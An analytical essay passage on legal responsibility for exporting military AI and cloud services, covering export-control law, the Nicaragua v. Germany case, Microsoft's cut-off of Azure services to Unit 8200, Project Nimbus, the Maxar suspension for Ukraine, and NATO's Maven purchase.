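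The United States, where most of the relevant suppliers are based, has rejected the view that Article 1 obliges states to make others comply. The International Court of Justice accepts that view, but a victim would have great difficulty getting a US court to enforce the obligation.

Human rights law adds a duty to regulate private companies. Boutin argues that a state must take reasonable steps to stop companies within its jurisdiction from contributing to abuses, including companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. The duty would apply even if the state itself had supplied nothing.

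### Arms-trade and export rules

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates exports of conventional weapons. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows that the items would be used to commit war crimes or certain other grave crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk that the items could be used in serious violations of IHL or human rights law.

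The Arms Trade Treaty lists physical weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and also covers ammunition and some parts and components. According to Boutin, AI used in weapons systems arguably counts as a component. This argument is plausible for software that guides a missile, but much less convincing for Maven, which runs on servers and can match a target with many different weapons. Ordinary cloud storage is almost certainly outside the treaty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

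The EU's common military list includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems, and EU export rules also cover electronic transfers, so a German company would probably need a licence to send a targeting platform to a foreign army. US arms-export rules also cover military software and some technical help with using it. General cloud services are harder to control through export rules because US regulators have usually treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of software.

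The home state also learns little from a licence about how the buyer will use the product. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) points out that officials can check where a weapon went more easily than they can check how a platform affected what a partner's officers saw and treated as urgent. It recommends logs that the proper authorities can review, and clear rules on who may challenge or override the software's output. The home state could make both a condition of the licence, but the buyer would have to let foreign officials see some of its targeting records, which many armies would refuse to do.

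### What Nicaragua v. Germany shows

Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024 over its arms exports to Israel. Nicaragua alleged that Germany was assisting genocide and breaches of international humanitarian law in Gaza, and asked the court for an immediate order suspending German military aid to Israel. The case concerns weapons, but a claim over exported targeting software would face the same obstacles.

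The International Court of Justice voted 15 to one to refuse the order Nicaragua had sought (*Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024*, 2024). Nicaragua said that German export approvals in 2023 were worth more than ten times those in 2022. Germany replied that their monthly value had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and that officials checked every licence for a clear risk of grave crimes. It added that 98 percent of the licences since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment" and only four were for "war weapons".

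These categories would be a poor guide to how much software contributes to unlawful strikes. Germany would almost certainly classify targeting software as "other military equipment", although a program that picks hundreds of targets could contribute more to such strikes than a crate of ammunition.

The refusal did not clear Germany, because the Court was deciding only whether to act before a full trial. It also rejected Germany's request to drop the case. The Court reminded all states that Article 1 applies to them even when they are not fighting, and that they have duties when they send arms to a party to a conflict. Judge Cleveland wrote that states must actively find out whether the weapons might be used in violations. Judge Tladi added that Germany's duty to take care continued after the order.

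The judges suggested that good export checks can protect a state at an early stage, but the Court's reasoning was very brief. Vice-President Sebutinde, who voted with the majority, and Judge Al-Khasawneh, who dissented, both criticised its brevity. Al-Khasawneh also pointed out that Germany had licensed 3,000 anti-tank weapons for use against an enemy without tanks.

The Court has not yet heard Nicaragua's main claims. Germany filed preliminary objections on 21 October 2025, and an order the next day gave Nicaragua until 23 February 2026 to reply (International Court of Justice, 2025). Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), an advocacy group's guide, explains that the objections suspended the rest of the case. According to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026), Germany argued at hearings from 7 to 10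 September 2026 that no legal dispute had existed when Nicaragua sued and that some of the events came before it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling.

Germany's other main objection, which matters most for software exports, is that the Court would have to judge Israel, which is not a party to the case. In pleadings published by the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany compares this to the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, in which the Court declined to decide a claim because it would first have had to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which was not a party. Goldmann (2026), in *Empty Promises*, finds most of Germany's objections unconvincing, but possibly not this one.

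The objection is strongest against a claim under Article 16, because that claim requires a wrongful act by the attacking state. It is weaker against a claim that the home state failed to check the risks before it approved an export, because a court could examine what officials asked and knew without ruling on any particular strike. If the Court accepted the objection for every claim, a home state could usually avoid judgment as long as the attacking state stayed out of the case.

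### Who can switch the service off

States and companies can stop a service much faster than any court can rule. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. This followed press reports, summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* says the company found evidence supporting parts of those reports, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

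Microsoft exercised the control here, and it mentions no order from the US government in its account. To protect the customer's privacy, it reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's data. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access. If Microsoft had to learn from a newspaper what might be on its servers, the US government could plausibly say that it had not known either, at least before the reports appeared.

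The connection to strikes is indirect. According to Associated Press reporting in Fortune, the Israeli military used Azure to process intelligence that it could cross-check with its own AI targeting systems. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the inquiry ended in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises better checks before national-security contracts but confirms that it still provides Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

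The data may have moved to another supplier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes a Guardian report that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google have supplied Israel since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud and AI services. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes leaked Israeli documents that show two unusual demands. One, according to The Jerusalem Post, bars the companies from suspending Israel's access even if it violates their terms of use. The other requires them to alert Israel secretly, through coded payments, when they have given Israeli data to a foreign authority and are barred from saying so. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations.

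If the reports are right, Israel used the Nimbus contract to deny its suppliers the kind of control that Microsoft used. It is not known whether the contract would cover Unit 8200's data. The contract also cannot bind the US government, which could still order an American company to stop. The secret signal would at best warn Israel of a foreign demand for its data.

The US government controlled Ukraine's access to a programme that shares commercial satellite images bought by the United States, many of them taken by the company Maxar. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in the programme. The United States agreed on 11 March to resume intelligence sharing, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

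The suspension put political pressure on Ukraine and was not based on any finding that Ukraine had misused the images. It could also have made Ukrainian strikes more dangerous for civilians. An army without recent images must still take every feasible precaution, but it has fewer ways to check a target. Civilians are safer if the army holds its fire as a result, but in more danger if it attacks using old images.

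It is not always clear whether a company is acting for itself or for its government. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection near Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. During the 2026 war in Iran, another American satellite company, Planet Labs, chose to withhold images of the conflict zone at the White House's request. Such a request can also make a strike harder to investigate, since commercial images helped to show that the Minab building was a school.

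### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of a version of Maven on 25 March 2025, the same month as the suspension in Ukraine. The contract between its communications agency and Palantir covers Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months. It did not publish the price or the full terms.

Palantir supplies the software for NATO's system, and US export law gives the US government some control over what the company may deliver. Neither Palantir nor the US government is publicly known to have restricted the system. Published information does not show whether NATO could keep it running if either stopped cooperating.

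When states share a system, responsibility is also divided among them. Suppose an analyst from one member state labels a school as a barracks, and another member's aircraft bombs it. The second state is responsible for the strike. The first would be responsible under Article 16 only if it knew the circumstances, which a careless label does not prove. The first state might still have breached its own duty to take precautions if its analyst helped to plan the attack.

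### What a foreign buyer cannot inspect or keep

A foreign buyer must test its software, as the Pentagon must, but it usually has less bargaining power. Gupta compares the problem with India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission for major changes, including fitting its own weapons. An army in the same position with targeting software might find a dangerous default setting and be unable to correct it.

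Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", by which a home state could have a supplier slow a service down or quietly provide a weaker model. She gives no example of this happening. The 200-millisecond delay she cites would matter far more in missile defence than in a half-hour target review. A less accurate model would be a more serious problem for targeting, because officers might not notice it. The buyer could probably catch the change by regularly repeating its update tests.

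She argues that foreign customers lack the protection Anthropic had when it challenged the Pentagon in court. This slightly overstates the problem, because a foreign ministry can negotiate a right to arbitration. But a supplier may have a good defence if its own government ordered the cut-off, and an award two years later would not help an army that lost its map during a battle.

### National or shared systems

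Supporters of national systems want the state responsible for a strike to control the software used in it. Its own officials could then inspect the code, approve updates and preserve the logs, and no foreign president could switch the system off. Keeping data centres at home would also reduce its exposure to other countries' wars. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

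Most countries cannot become fully independent of foreign AI suppliers. According to Gupta, 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI, but its national model runs on Nvidia chips. A country could still own its targeting software without making the chips, because the computers it already has would keep working if a chip shipment were delayed.

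Another drawback of a national system, which its supporters seldom mention, is that no foreign company or government can withdraw software that an army built itself after credible reports of unlawful attacks. Microsoft could disable Azure services, but not the targeting systems that Israel had built.

Allies that fight together need to see the same map, and a small country could not afford to build or test a platform like Maven alone. Countries that share a system can also demand more from the supplier than a single buyer can. Gupta wants middle powers to negotiate as a bloc for disclosure of training data and notice of important changes. But one wrong label or bad update in a shared system can reach every member at once.

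For most states, a shared platform with some national control is more realistic than either extreme. Each state could keep its own target database and logs, decide what counts as a military object, and hold a tested copy of the last approved software version that runs without the supplier. If a state were cut off as Ukraine was, its officers would lose new data but could still see how old their existing pictures were.

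Gupta also wants contracts to forbid suppliers from withdrawing a service on their own initiative during a conflict. This would prevent a supplier from suddenly cutting off an army that is defending its country. Without exceptions, the ban would also repeat the reported problem with Nimbus, because a company would have to keep serving a customer it knew was attacking civilians. A better clause would require the service to continue during commercial or political disputes, but let the supplier suspend the relevant functions if there was credible evidence of serious IHL violations. The parties would have to name an outside arbiter in advance, since neither the army nor the supplier's home government is neutral.
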